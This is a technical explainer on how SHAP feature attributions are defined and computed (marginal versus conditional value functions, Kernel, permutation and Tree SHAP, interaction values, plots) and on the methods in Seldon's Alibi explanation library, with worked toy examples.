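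Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then assumed the features were independent to make the calculation easier. Their method therefore estimates the marginal version, as *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, points out. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) lists Kernel SHAP, Linear SHAP and Tree SHAP as algorithms that use the marginal version in practice. The two versions give the same values when the features really are independent, as the symptoms were in the second calculation above.

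They differ when the model uses only $x_1$, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Suppose the average of $x_1$ is 0 and we want to explain the output for $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

| | Independent draws | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with $x_2$ known | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
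| SHAP value of $x_1$ | (1 + 1)/2 = **1** | (1 + 0)/2 = **0.5** |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | (0 + 0)/2 = **0** | (0 + 1)/2 = **0.5** |

The disagreement comes entirely from the third row. If we learn that $x_2$ is 1, we can infer that $x_1$ is also 1 and predict the output, but setting the model's second input to 1 while leaving the first alone doesn't change the output.

### The case for independent draws

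Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue that conditioning is wrong in principle. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers someone feeds into the program. Income and education may affect each other in the real world in ways nobody fully understands, but inside the program the only causal relation is that the inputs determine the output. To find out what an input does, we should therefore change it and leave the others as they were, and averaging over independent draws does this. On this view, the 2017 shortcut was right and the definition it approximated was mistaken, so estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

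Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate the problem with a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditioning gave non-zero attributions to the other seven too. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

They also found that conditioning directly on the training data can fail when the data are sparse. If no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature, such as body mass index or blood pressure, then any one value identifies this patient and so determines the prediction. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same amount. A tiny amount of random noise in the data could therefore give sex and body mass index identical attributions. Averaging over similar patients instead avoids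 this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues argue that $v(S)$ should be the best prediction of the model's output given only the features in $S$. If "best" means the smallest average squared error, that prediction is the conditional expectation. Features in real data are rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In their simulations, their methods came closer to the true Shapley values than Kernel SHAP did. But they defined the true values using the conditional expectation, so someone like Janzing, who rejects that definition, has no reason to be persuaded by these results.

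A more troubling objection is that independent draws can create impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If we keep the first two and draw the third independently, it will almost never equal their product. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs affect the explanation of an ordinary case. Kumar and colleagues add that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but not on the impossible inputs.

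The two-feature example has a milder version of the same problem. A model that uses $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ gives the same output as the original for every input that can occur, but with independent draws the two models' SHAP values are reversed. Conditioning gives both models the same explanation. Which method is preferable depends on whether we count the two as different models.

Kumar and colleagues don't think conditioning is the solution either, and call the choice a catch-22. Conditioning requires a separate statistical model of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model end up in the explanation. The results also depend on which features are included. If we add a second exact copy, $x_3$, to the example, conditioning gives each feature one third instead of one half, though neither the model nor its prediction has changed. Independent draws still give 1, 0 and 0.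 Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers, depending on whether the feature list includes a harmless-looking duplicate of a sensitive feature.

Some researchers assign credit using knowledge of which features determine others. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model in which the first feature determines the second. When the features are drawn independently, the second feature's credit is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Taking the dependency into account moves exactly half of that credit to the first feature. An earlier proposal by Christopher Frye and colleagues averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so a fully redundant effect gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the explanation then depends on how much the user knows about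 causes.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both versions are useful for different purposes. They call independent draws "true to the model" because this method credits only features that the model uses, and conditioning "true to the data" because it also credits features that carry the same information as those the model uses.

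Their first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the mean. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's SHAP value under independent draws is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the distance from the mean. That is also how much the output changes when we set the feature to its mean. The experiment illustrates why a refused applicant would want this version, but it is not independent evidence that it works better.

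The second experiment was a fairer test because the right answer didn't come from either definition. The researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response, which they calculated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by their conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking them by values from independent draws. A biologist choosing which genes to test next should care more about this than about which gene the model happened to pick. However, the researchers also tried an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so a scientist can get some of the same benefit by changing the model and keeping independent draws.

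The same property that worries Sundararajan and Najmi can be useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from a US health survey of 25,535 people, and left out body mass index. Conditioning still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor might find this credit useful as evidence that the model's inputs carry information about race, but it wouldn't be evidence that race is one of those inputs.

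Independent draws seem the better default for explaining the refused loan, as long as they are not too unrealistic. If two inputs are closely related, the user should check whether the model gives sensible predictions for the combinations the draws create.

There is still no agreed standard for which version to use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP use the marginal version by default, but argues for the conditional version when features are dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard in the field. If a paper says only "we computed SHAP values", readers therefore can't tell which version it used.

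The choice of value function may matter less to the people who use the explanations than this debate suggests. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Participants found explanations clearest when the method drew every unknown feature separately, which breaks all the correlations in the data. Conditional explanations increased participants' confidence the most but did not make their decisions more accurate. The odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.6 times those without an explanation.

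## How does the SHAP library compute its values?

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every subset of known features, and $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets. The patient's two symptoms have four subsets, but twenty features have about a million and thirty have about a billion. Each subset takes many runs of the model, because the library fills in the unknown features from the background data and averages the results. With 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction from twenty features would take about 105 million runs.

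The SHAP package contains several algorithms, called explainers, for different kinds of model. The exact explainer does the whole calculation, and SHAP's documentation recommends it when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background data. SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes how this explainer orders the subsets so that as few inputs as possible change from one to the next, which can save some runs of the model. For larger inputs, an explainer has to sample the subsets or use the model's structure.

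### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits a linear surrogate to perturbations, as LIME does, but with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved that the surrogate's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if there is no penalty for complexity and each subset of $s$ known features has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

For four features, the weights are:

| Known features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
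|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subsets | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of each subset | infinite | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | infinite |

LIME's kernel gives less weight to a perturbation the more it differs from the original input. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so with four features, a subset with one known feature gets the same weight as a subset with three. The symmetry makes sense because a feature's Shapley value depends on what it adds to an empty record as well as what it adds to a nearly complete one.

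The formula divides by zero for the empty and full subsets, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate must have no error on either. For the empty subset, this fixes the starting value at the base value, and for the full subset, it forces the attributions to add up to the prediction. The software can avoid infinite numbers by using these two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns, then fitting the rest by ordinary weighted least squares.

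We can do this by hand for the patient, using a person with no symptoms as the reference. The constraints are $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_F + \phi_C = 2$. The two remaining subsets, fever alone and cough alone, each have a score of 5 and a weight of 0.5, so we minimise

$$0.5\,(5-\phi_F)^2 + 0.5\,(5-\phi_C)^2.$$

Replacing $\phi_C$ with $2-\phi_F$ gives $0.5(5-\phi_F)^2 + 0.5(3+\phi_F)^2$, which is smallest at $\phi_F = 1$. Fever and cough therefore get +1 each, as they did when we averaged over the two orders. Kernel SHAP gives the right Shapley values even though its surrogate fits the model poorly for patients with one symptom.

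LIME with equal weights also gave +1 for each symptom, but its starting value was 2, so its explanation added up to 4. With more than two features, equal weights would generally change the coefficients too.

### How much Kernel SHAP leaves out

By default, Kernel SHAP uses $2M + 2048$ subsets for $M$ features, according to SHAP's documentation. This covers every subset for up to 11 features. For 30 features, it is 2,108 subsets, or about two in every million. The Python library chooses them by semi-deterministic sampling by default, according to the change log of shapr, an R package for Shapley values. It includes every subset of the most heavily weighted sizes, as far as the budget allows, and draws the others at random.

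Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, Kernel SHAP has kept only ten features by default. It selects them with Lasso, much as the 2016 version of LIME did, and then refits the surrogate. The ten values still add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, but they aren't the true Shapley values if more than ten features have nonzero Shapley values. A feature may get a zero only because Lasso didn't select it. Users who want values for all 30 features have to change this setting.

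Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with an older method that samples the Shapley formula directly. They used two decision trees, one that relied on all 10 of its features and one that relied on 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP was more accurate than the older method for the same number of model runs, especially with feature selection. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. The comparison tracked only one feature of one input for each tree, so it is limited evidence of how large the errors are in other models.

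### Sampling the orders instead

The permutation explainer puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then repeats this in the reverse order. The patient's two symptoms have only two possible orders, so one pass in each direction produces the exact answer.

According to the SHAP documentation, adding the features in one order and then in reverse gives exact Shapley values for any number of features, as long as they interact only in pairs. When two features interact, the one added later gets the credit for the interaction, so averaging the two passes gives each feature half, which is its Shapley share. This fails for three features that have an effect only when all are present. The last one added gets all the credit, so the two passes give half each to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one. The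 Shapley value gives each a third, and the explainer has to average over more orders to approach that.

*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that Kernel SHAP is also exact for pairwise interactions if it samples subsets in matching pairs, and that the errors of both sampling methods approach a bell curve as the sample grows. Users can therefore put error bars on the values, and can expect to need four times as many samples to halve the error. But only the paired permutation method has what the paper calls the additive recovery property. For example, a feature that doesn't interact with any other adds the same amount in every order, so the permutation method always gets its value right. In Kernel SHAP's regression, sampling error from other features can change that feature's coefficient.

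For $M$ features, the permutation explainer evaluates $2(M+1)$ subsets in one forward and reverse pass, or 62 for 30 features. Ten passes need 620, fewer than a third of Kernel SHAP's default. The permutation explainer seems the better choice for a black-box model with tabular inputs, unless interactions among three or more features are important.

### Tree SHAP

Random forests and gradient-boosted models, such as those built with XGBoost, combine the outputs of many decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed how to calculate SHAP values for these models exactly, without sampling. A feature's SHAP value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for each tree, so the trees can be explained one at a time.

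To find the output for a subset of known features, we start at the root. If the tree tests a known feature, we follow the branch that matches the input. If the feature is unknown, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training samples that went down it. The weighted average of the leaves we reach is the value of the subset.

Doing this separately for every subset takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees and $L$ is the largest number of leaves in any of them. Tree SHAP avoids this by working leaf by leaf. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf can get credit from it, and their number is at most the depth of the tree, $D$.

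The sickness score can be written as a tree that tests fever first and then cough. Suppose a quarter of the training patients ended up in each leaf. If neither symptom is known, the leaf for patients with both contributes a quarter of its score of 2, which is 0.5. With one symptom known it contributes 1, and with both known it contributes 2. Each step from one known symptom to the next therefore adds 0.5 or 1, and fever's credit from this leaf is the average, 0.75. The same calculation for the other leaves gives:

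| Leaf | Score | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Fever only | 5 | +0.625 | −1.875 |
| Cough only | 5 | −1.875 | +0.625 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SHAP value** | | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

These match the values we found earlier with background patients, half of whom had each symptom.

The Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size, so even when a path has many features, Tree SHAP can keep one total for all subsets of each size instead of listing them. The algorithm updates these totals for each new feature on the way down the tree, which takes at most about $D$ steps per feature. At the leaf, it removes each feature from the totals in turn to find what that feature contributed. Removing up to $D$ features at about $D$ steps each takes up to about $D^2$ steps per leaf, so the time for the whole model is proportional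 to $TLD^2$.

For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, this replaces a factor of $2^{100}$ with a factor of 100. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an XGBoost model of that size in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) speeds up the calculation for each tree by treating the list of totals by size as the coefficients of a polynomial and using polynomial arithmetic. The SHAP package also has a version for graphics processors, which SHAP's *API Reference* still labels experimental.

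An older and even simpler method, by Ando Saabas, follows the input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. It considers features only in the order of the splits, which can produce strange results. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a disease-risk model that returns 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Adding 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough makes cough matter more, and cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. But the new tree tests cough first, so Saabas's method lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25. The package still offers Saabas's method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it gives too much weight to splits lower in the tree.

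### The two modes of Tree SHAP

The calculation above is Tree SHAP's *path-dependent* mode. It doesn't need background data, because the model records how many training samples went down each branch. The *interventional* mode instead draws values for the unknown features from user-supplied background data, as the marginal value function requires. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000.

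Lundberg and colleagues presented the path-dependent mode as an estimate of the conditional value function, but it can give quite different results. Suppose that half the training patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 80% of those with either symptom also have the other. The average score is then 1.8. We can write the sickness score as a tree that tests fever first or as one that tests cough first, and each patient gets the same score from both trees.

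| Method | Base value | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests fever first | 1.8 | −0.35 | +0.55 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests cough first | 1.8 | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.8 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The true conditional values are also +0.10 each, because the two symptoms are interchangeable. The path-dependent mode treats them differently because of where the tree tests them. In the tree that tests fever first, the algorithm conditions on fever but not on cough. If only fever is known, it averages over patients with a fever, 80% of whom have a cough. If only cough is known, it still weights both fever branches equally, although 80% of patients with a cough have a fever.

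Someone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs should therefore supply background data and use the interventional mode. The default setting, "auto", uses that mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The first example on the SHAP page of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, supplies no background data, so people who copy it for their own tree model will get path-dependent values.

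Readers can also misread the units. For a two-class XGBoost model, Tree SHAP by default explains the logarithm of the odds, not the probability. A SHAP value of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%. Tree SHAP can explain the probability directly only in interventional mode.

### Separating out interactions

SHAP values of +1 and +1 hide the most important fact about the sickness score, which is that two symptoms together are less serious than either alone. *SHAP interaction values* separate this effect from the rest. For two features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other known features, the interaction is

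$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Averaging this over the possible sets $S$, with Shapley-style weights, gives the total interaction, which is divided equally between the two features. For the patient, with a healthy person as the reference, the total interaction is $2 - 5 - 5 + 0 = -8$, so each symptom gets −4. Subtracting −4 from fever's SHAP value of 1 leaves a main effect of 5, and the calculation for cough is the same.

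| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| **Fever** | 5 | −4 |
| **Cough** | −4 | 5 |

Each row adds up to that symptom's SHAP value, and the whole table adds up to 2. The entries come from the coefficients in the model's formula, $5F + 5C - 8FC$. If the earlier background patients were the reference, the main effects would be 0.5 and the interaction entries −1.

For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues calculate these tables by running Tree SHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown. This multiplies the running time by about the number of features, to $TMLD^2$. Interaction values can be useful enough to justify the longer running time. In a model of deaths trained on US health survey data, they showed that the extra risk for men peaks at around age 60. But 30 features have 435 pairs, far more than most people will read. A separate Python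 package, shapiq, specialises in Shapley interactions, and its documentation lists at least eleven estimation algorithms, including versions of Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling.

### Linear models, neural networks and groups of features

The linear explainer multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, as in the previous section. This is exact when the features are independent. The explainer can also account for correlations if it estimates how the features vary together. Lundberg and Lee give the base value of a linear model as its constant term, but that is right only when the coefficients times the feature means add up to zero. The base value should be the model's average output, or the base value and attributions won't add up to the prediction.

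The deep explainer, for neural networks, uses Deep SHAP, which builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the value of each unit in the network with its value for a reference input. Deep SHAP finds the SHAP values for each small component of the network and combines them from the output back to the inputs, as if each component responded linearly. Suppose a unit outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't, and two features contribute 4 and 1, raising the total from 0 to 5. The output rises from 0 to 2, or 0.4 for each unit of input, so Deep SHAP assigns the features 1.6 and 0.4. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because the larger contribution alone gives an output of 1 and the smaller alone gives 0.

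Lundberg and Lee tested whether closer approximations of the Shapley values make a practical difference. They used attributions to choose which pixels to mask in images of handwritten digits, to try to make a network read an 8 as a 3. Over 20 images, methods that approximated the Shapley values better changed the network's output more. The test used Kernel SHAP with 50,000 samples, so it is stronger evidence for the usefulness of accurate SHAP values in general than for Deep SHAP's shortcuts.

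The gradient explainer also works on neural networks. It averages gradients at points between the input and the background rows, which approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the model is roughly linear between those points. It is slower than the deep explainer, and neither is exact.

The partition explainer is useful for text and images, which may have hundreds of words or image regions. It arranges the features in a hierarchy of groups and calculates *Owen values*, which average only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. If A and B form a group and C is on its own, the order A, C, B is excluded. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of subsets grows with $M^2$ instead of $2^M$, so exact calculation is practical for up to about 100 features. But the result depends on the grouping and can differ from the ordinary Shapley values even without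 sampling error. Since June 2025, SHAP has also offered Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups nested inside larger groups.

| Explainer | Kind of model | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any, with few features | Yes |
| Kernel | Any | Yes, if it keeps every feature and either covers every subset or samples them in matching pairs when features interact only in pairs |
| Permutation | Any | Yes, if features interact only in pairs |
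| Tree | Decision trees and their combinations | Yes, for the chosen mode |
| Linear | Linear | Yes, if features are independent |
| Deep | Neural networks | No |
| Gradient | Neural networks | No |
| Partition | Any, often text or images | Can be exact for Owen values |

### What the library chooses by default

Most users can leave the choice of algorithm to SHAP, which reached version 0.54.1 in October 2026. The current documentation says only that the automatic setting tries to choose the best one for the model and data. An older copy of SHAP's source file *_explainer.py* shows the rules the package used at the time. It tried the linear explainer first, then the tree explainer, then one for additive models, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. For other models with tabular inputs, it used the exact explainer for up to ten features and the permutation explainer for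 more. It usually used the partition explainer for text and images.

These rules never selected Deep SHAP or Kernel SHAP, the best-known method that works on any model. Users had to request either by name. A paper that reports using "SHAP" on a neural network may therefore have used permutation sampling. Readers need to know the explainer and its settings to judge the likely error.

### Reading the plots

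A *waterfall plot* shows one explanation. It starts at the base value and adds one bar for each feature until it reaches the prediction. Features that raise the output have red bars, and those that lower it have blue bars. For the patient, with the independent background population, the plot would start at 3 and have two blue bars of 0.5 each, ending at 2. A *force plot* shows the same numbers along a single line.

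A *beeswarm plot* shows many explanations at once. Each feature has a row, with a dot for each prediction placed at the feature's SHAP value. The colours have a different meaning here, which is easy to miss. Red means that the feature's own value is high and blue that it is low, so a red dot can be on the negative side. In the sickness model, fever's SHAP value is −0.5 or +1.5 for patients with a fever and +0.5 or −1.5 for those without, depending on whether they have a cough. Fever's row would therefore have red and blue dots on both sides of zero, a sign that its effect depends on another feature.

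A *scatter plot* of one feature's value against its SHAP value makes this easier to see. If people with the same feature value have different SHAP values, the vertical spread comes from interactions with other features. Colouring the dots by a second feature can help identify which one is involved.

A *bar plot* shows each feature's average absolute SHAP value, ranking the features for the model as a whole. In the sickness model, with all four kinds of patient equally common, fever and cough each get a bar of length 1. The plot would look the same for a model in which each symptom always adds 2 to the score.

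## What does the Alibi library contain, and how is it used?

Alibi contains thirteen methods for explaining a model, two for judging how far to trust a prediction and one for summarising a dataset. The explanation methods share an interface, so users can switch between them with few changes to their code.

### From a model to an explanation

The interface follows scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. The user creates an explainer, fits it if the method needs training data, and calls `explain` on an input. A black-box explainer takes a prediction function, while a white-box one takes the model itself. Klaise and colleagues demonstrate this with the iris dataset, which records the petal and sepal measurements of 150 flowers from three species. With different variable names, their code is:

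```python
explainer = AnchorTabular(predict_species, measurements)
explainer.fit(training_flowers)
result = explainer.explain(new_flower)
```

The result has two parts. `meta` records the method and its settings, which here include a precision threshold of 0.95 and no fixed random seed. `data` holds the explanation, an anchor, which is the rule that petal width is over 1.80 cm and sepal width is at most 2.80 cm. Its precision is 0.98, so the model nearly always predicts the same species for flowers that satisfy the rule. Its coverage is 0.32, which should mean that the rule applies to about a third of flowers.

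That coverage can't be right. The explainer cuts each measurement at its quartiles, and 1.80 cm is the upper quartile of petal width, so at most a quarter of the flowers can exceed it. Seldon's *Anchor explanations on the Iris dataset* trains a random forest on the first 145 flowers, and only 11 of those, about 8%, satisfy both conditions. An older copy of Seldon's example gives the same rule with a precision of 0.99 and a coverage below 0.1. A bug probably caused the error. According to Seldon's change log (2024), version 0.5.6 corrected a faulty coverage calculation in February 2021, a month after Klaise and colleagues submitted their paper.

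Klaise and colleagues describe the metadata as an audit trail. An audit trail is useful to a bank that may have to defend an explanation months later, but the metadata they print don't include the Alibi version, which a reader would need to connect the wrong coverage with the bug.

### The thirteen methods

The methods on Alibi's PyPI page fall into five groups:

| Question | Methods | Access to the model |
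|---|---|---|
| How does a feature affect predictions in general? | Accumulated local effects, partial dependence, partial dependence variance, permutation importance | Black-box; the two partial dependence methods also have white-box versions |
| Which features suffice for this prediction? | Anchors | Black-box |
| What would have to be different? | Contrastive explanations, counterfactuals, prototype counterfactuals, counterfactuals by reinforcement learning | Black-box, but the first three assume a differentiable model |
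| How much did each feature count? | Integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP | White-box, except Kernel SHAP |
| Which training examples are similar? | Similarity explanations | White-box |

Only the first group is purely global. *Partial dependence* sets a feature to the same value for everyone in a dataset and averages the model's outputs. If each symptom is independently present in half the patients, the average sickness score is 3.5 when everyone has a fever and 2.5 when nobody does. Fever therefore adds 1 on average, which hides its opposite effects in people with and without a cough. *Partial dependence variance* measures how much these averages vary, giving one number per feature.

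*Accumulated local effects* divides a numerical feature into narrow ranges, measures how much the model's output changes across each range using only the people in that range, and adds up the changes. This avoids most of the impossible combinations of feature values that partial dependence can create. *Permutation importance* shuffles one column and measures how much worse the model performs, so it also requires the correct outcomes.

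### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradient for each feature along the way. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* gives the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

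where $F$ is the chosen output of the model and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. Alibi approximates the integral with 50 steps by default.

Suppose the two symptoms can take fractional values, and we use a healthy person as the baseline for the patient. The gradient for fever is $5 - 8C$, which falls steadily from 5 at the baseline to −3 at the patient, averaging 1. The gradient for cough behaves the same way, so each symptom gets +1. Using only the gradient at the patient would give −3 for each.

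These are also the Shapley values with a healthy person as the reference, but integrated gradients doesn't always match the Shapley values. For the network unit used earlier to illustrate Deep SHAP, it gives the same attributions as Deep SHAP, which differ slightly from the Shapley values. Like SHAP values, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, which Seldon calls completeness.

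The choice of baseline matters here as much as the choice of reference does in SHAP. Alibi sets every baseline feature to zero by default, which for an image means solid black. Seldon points out that this would mislead for a model that distinguishes day from night. A black pixel matches the baseline, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and the pixel gets no attribution, even though darkness is the main evidence for night.

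There is no gradient between one word and another, so for text the user can instead apply the method to the embedding layer, where the network has turned each word into a list of numbers.

### Similar training examples

A similarity explanation justifies a prediction by pointing to similar training examples. Seldon's *Similarity* suggests reading it as "this X is a Y because a similar X′ is a Y". Alibi measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing how the network would have to change to do better on each. It doesn't rely on appearance, because two photographs can look alike to a person while the network treats them very differently.

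During training, a network adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, which measures how wrong its prediction is for an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ describes how the loss responds to small changes in each parameter. If two examples have similar gradients, a small adjustment that helps with one also helps with the other. Alibi's default score is the dot product of the two gradients:

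$$k(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z').$$

A training example with a large gradient can get a high score under this rule whatever input the user wants to explain. Suppose a network has two parameters and the input's gradient is (1, 0). A training example with gradient (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9, while an outlier with gradient (5, 5) scores 5. The cosine version divides by the lengths of both gradients, which changes the scores to 0.99 and 0.71 and puts the closer match first. Seldon notes that the top matches under the default may belong to a different class from the input, and that this is much less likely with the cosine version. The cosine version seems better for most users, but they have to select it by name.

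The explainer scores every row that the user passes to `fit` and returns the five most similar and the five least similar. It doesn't check whether the model was trained on those rows, so someone who fits it on other data will get "training examples" that had no influence on the model. Storing the gradients speeds up later explanations but can take a lot of memory, since each gradient has one entry for every trainable parameter in the network. This is a serious obstacle for language models. *Select or Project?* (2026) compares ways of shortening their gradients, either by keeping only some components or by projecting them into fewer dimensions.

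### Two measures of confidence

A *trust score* checks a classifier's prediction against the nearest training examples. It is the distance from the input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. If a model refuses an applicant who is at distance 1 from refused applicants in the training data and distance 3 from approved ones, the trust score is 3. If the distances were reversed, the score would be one third, and the loan officer would have a reason to review the decision.

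The score can be zero or any positive number, so it isn't a probability. It also depends on the features' units. If income is in pounds and age in years, a difference of £1,000 outweighs a difference of 30 years unless the user rescales them. Seldon's *TrustScores* recommends the method for data with a small or moderate number of features, and suggests compressing images first. An optional filter can remove outliers from the training data, so that one oddly labelled applicant doesn't make predictions for similar applicants look reliable.

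The *linearity measure* estimates how far the model is from linear near an input $v$. It mixes the input with a nearby one, $v_i$, and compares the model's output for the mixture with the same mixture of the two outputs. In Seldon's *LinearityMeasure*, the version that compares pairs averages this gap over $N$ neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl|M\bigl(t\,v + (1-t)\,v_i\bigr) - \bigl[t\,M(v) + (1-t)\,M(v_i)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

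$M$ is the model and $t$ is the original input's share of the mixture. The result is zero if the model is linear. For the patient and a healthy person, the average of the two scores is 1, but someone halfway between them scores 3, so the gap is 2. For the patient and someone with only a cough, the average and the halfway score are both 3.5, so the gap is zero. The sickness score is linear when one symptom changes and non-linear only when both change.

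If the value is large, LIME's linear surrogate may fit badly near this input. But the measure is in the units of the model's output, so users have to compare several inputs to judge what counts as large. For classifiers, Alibi uses the logarithms of the probabilities, and Seldon warns that the result can differ from the one users would get with full access to the model.

Alibi's remaining tool, ProtoSelect, picks a small set of typical examples from each class in a dataset. Users can read these examples as a summary of the dataset or classify a new case by finding the example nearest to it.

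### What Alibi adds to SHAP

Alibi's two SHAP explainers add some conveniences to the SHAP package, the most useful of which is a way to handle categories. Many models store marital status as one column for "married" and another for "divorced", each with a 1 or a 0. If Kernel SHAP treats these as separate features, it can create applicants who are both married and divorced, or neither. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* shows how to group the columns so that they always change together and get one SHAP value. Alibi can also calculate a value for each column and add them up afterwards, but this takes longer and the impossible applicants still affect the total.

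Alibi can also shrink the background data by random sampling or by clustering similar rows and weighting each cluster by its size. It warns users who supply more than 300 background rows to Kernel SHAP.

The third addition is running many Kernel SHAP explanations in parallel with Ray, a framework for distributing work over several processors or machines. In *How Seldon's Alibi and Ray make Model Explainability Easy and Scalable*, Chambers reports linear scaling in a test with 2,560 predictions on a machine with 32 virtual cores, but adds that the gains tapered off because the cores were virtual. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers module*, too, large gains can be expected only from physical cores. Running explanations in parallel saves time but not computation, because each explanation still needs the same number of model runs.

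Alibi uses an old version of SHAP. Seldon last raised the limit on the SHAP version in January 2024, to 0.44.0, so Alibi users don't get the newer default of keeping ten features. According to Alibi's documentation, Kernel SHAP instead selects features by a statistical criterion whenever it samples fewer than 20% of the subsets. With the default number of samples, this happens when there are 14 or more features. The same model and data can therefore produce different SHAP values in Alibi and SHAP.

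### Explaining a model in production

Klaise and colleagues wanted Alibi to run beside a deployed model, so that a loan officer could request an explanation of a refusal when it happens. Most explanation libraries are instead meant for an analyst working at a computer. They connected Alibi to two systems for deploying models, Seldon Core and KFServing. Seldon's *Explainability* describes an explainer for Seldon Core as a separate component whose configuration specifies the type of explanation and the name of the model to query. A developer can build the explainer with a local copy of the model and later switch it to the deployed one.

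A black-box explainer can put a heavy load on that model. With 30 features, 300 background rows and the default number of subsets, Kernel SHAP runs the model on 632,400 inputs to produce one explanation. A bank would probably want a second copy of the model for explanations, so that they don't slow down its decisions.

The choice of methods is also narrower in production. Seldon's *Model Explanations* lists only three for its commercial platform: anchors for tables, anchors for images, and Kernel SHAP for tables.

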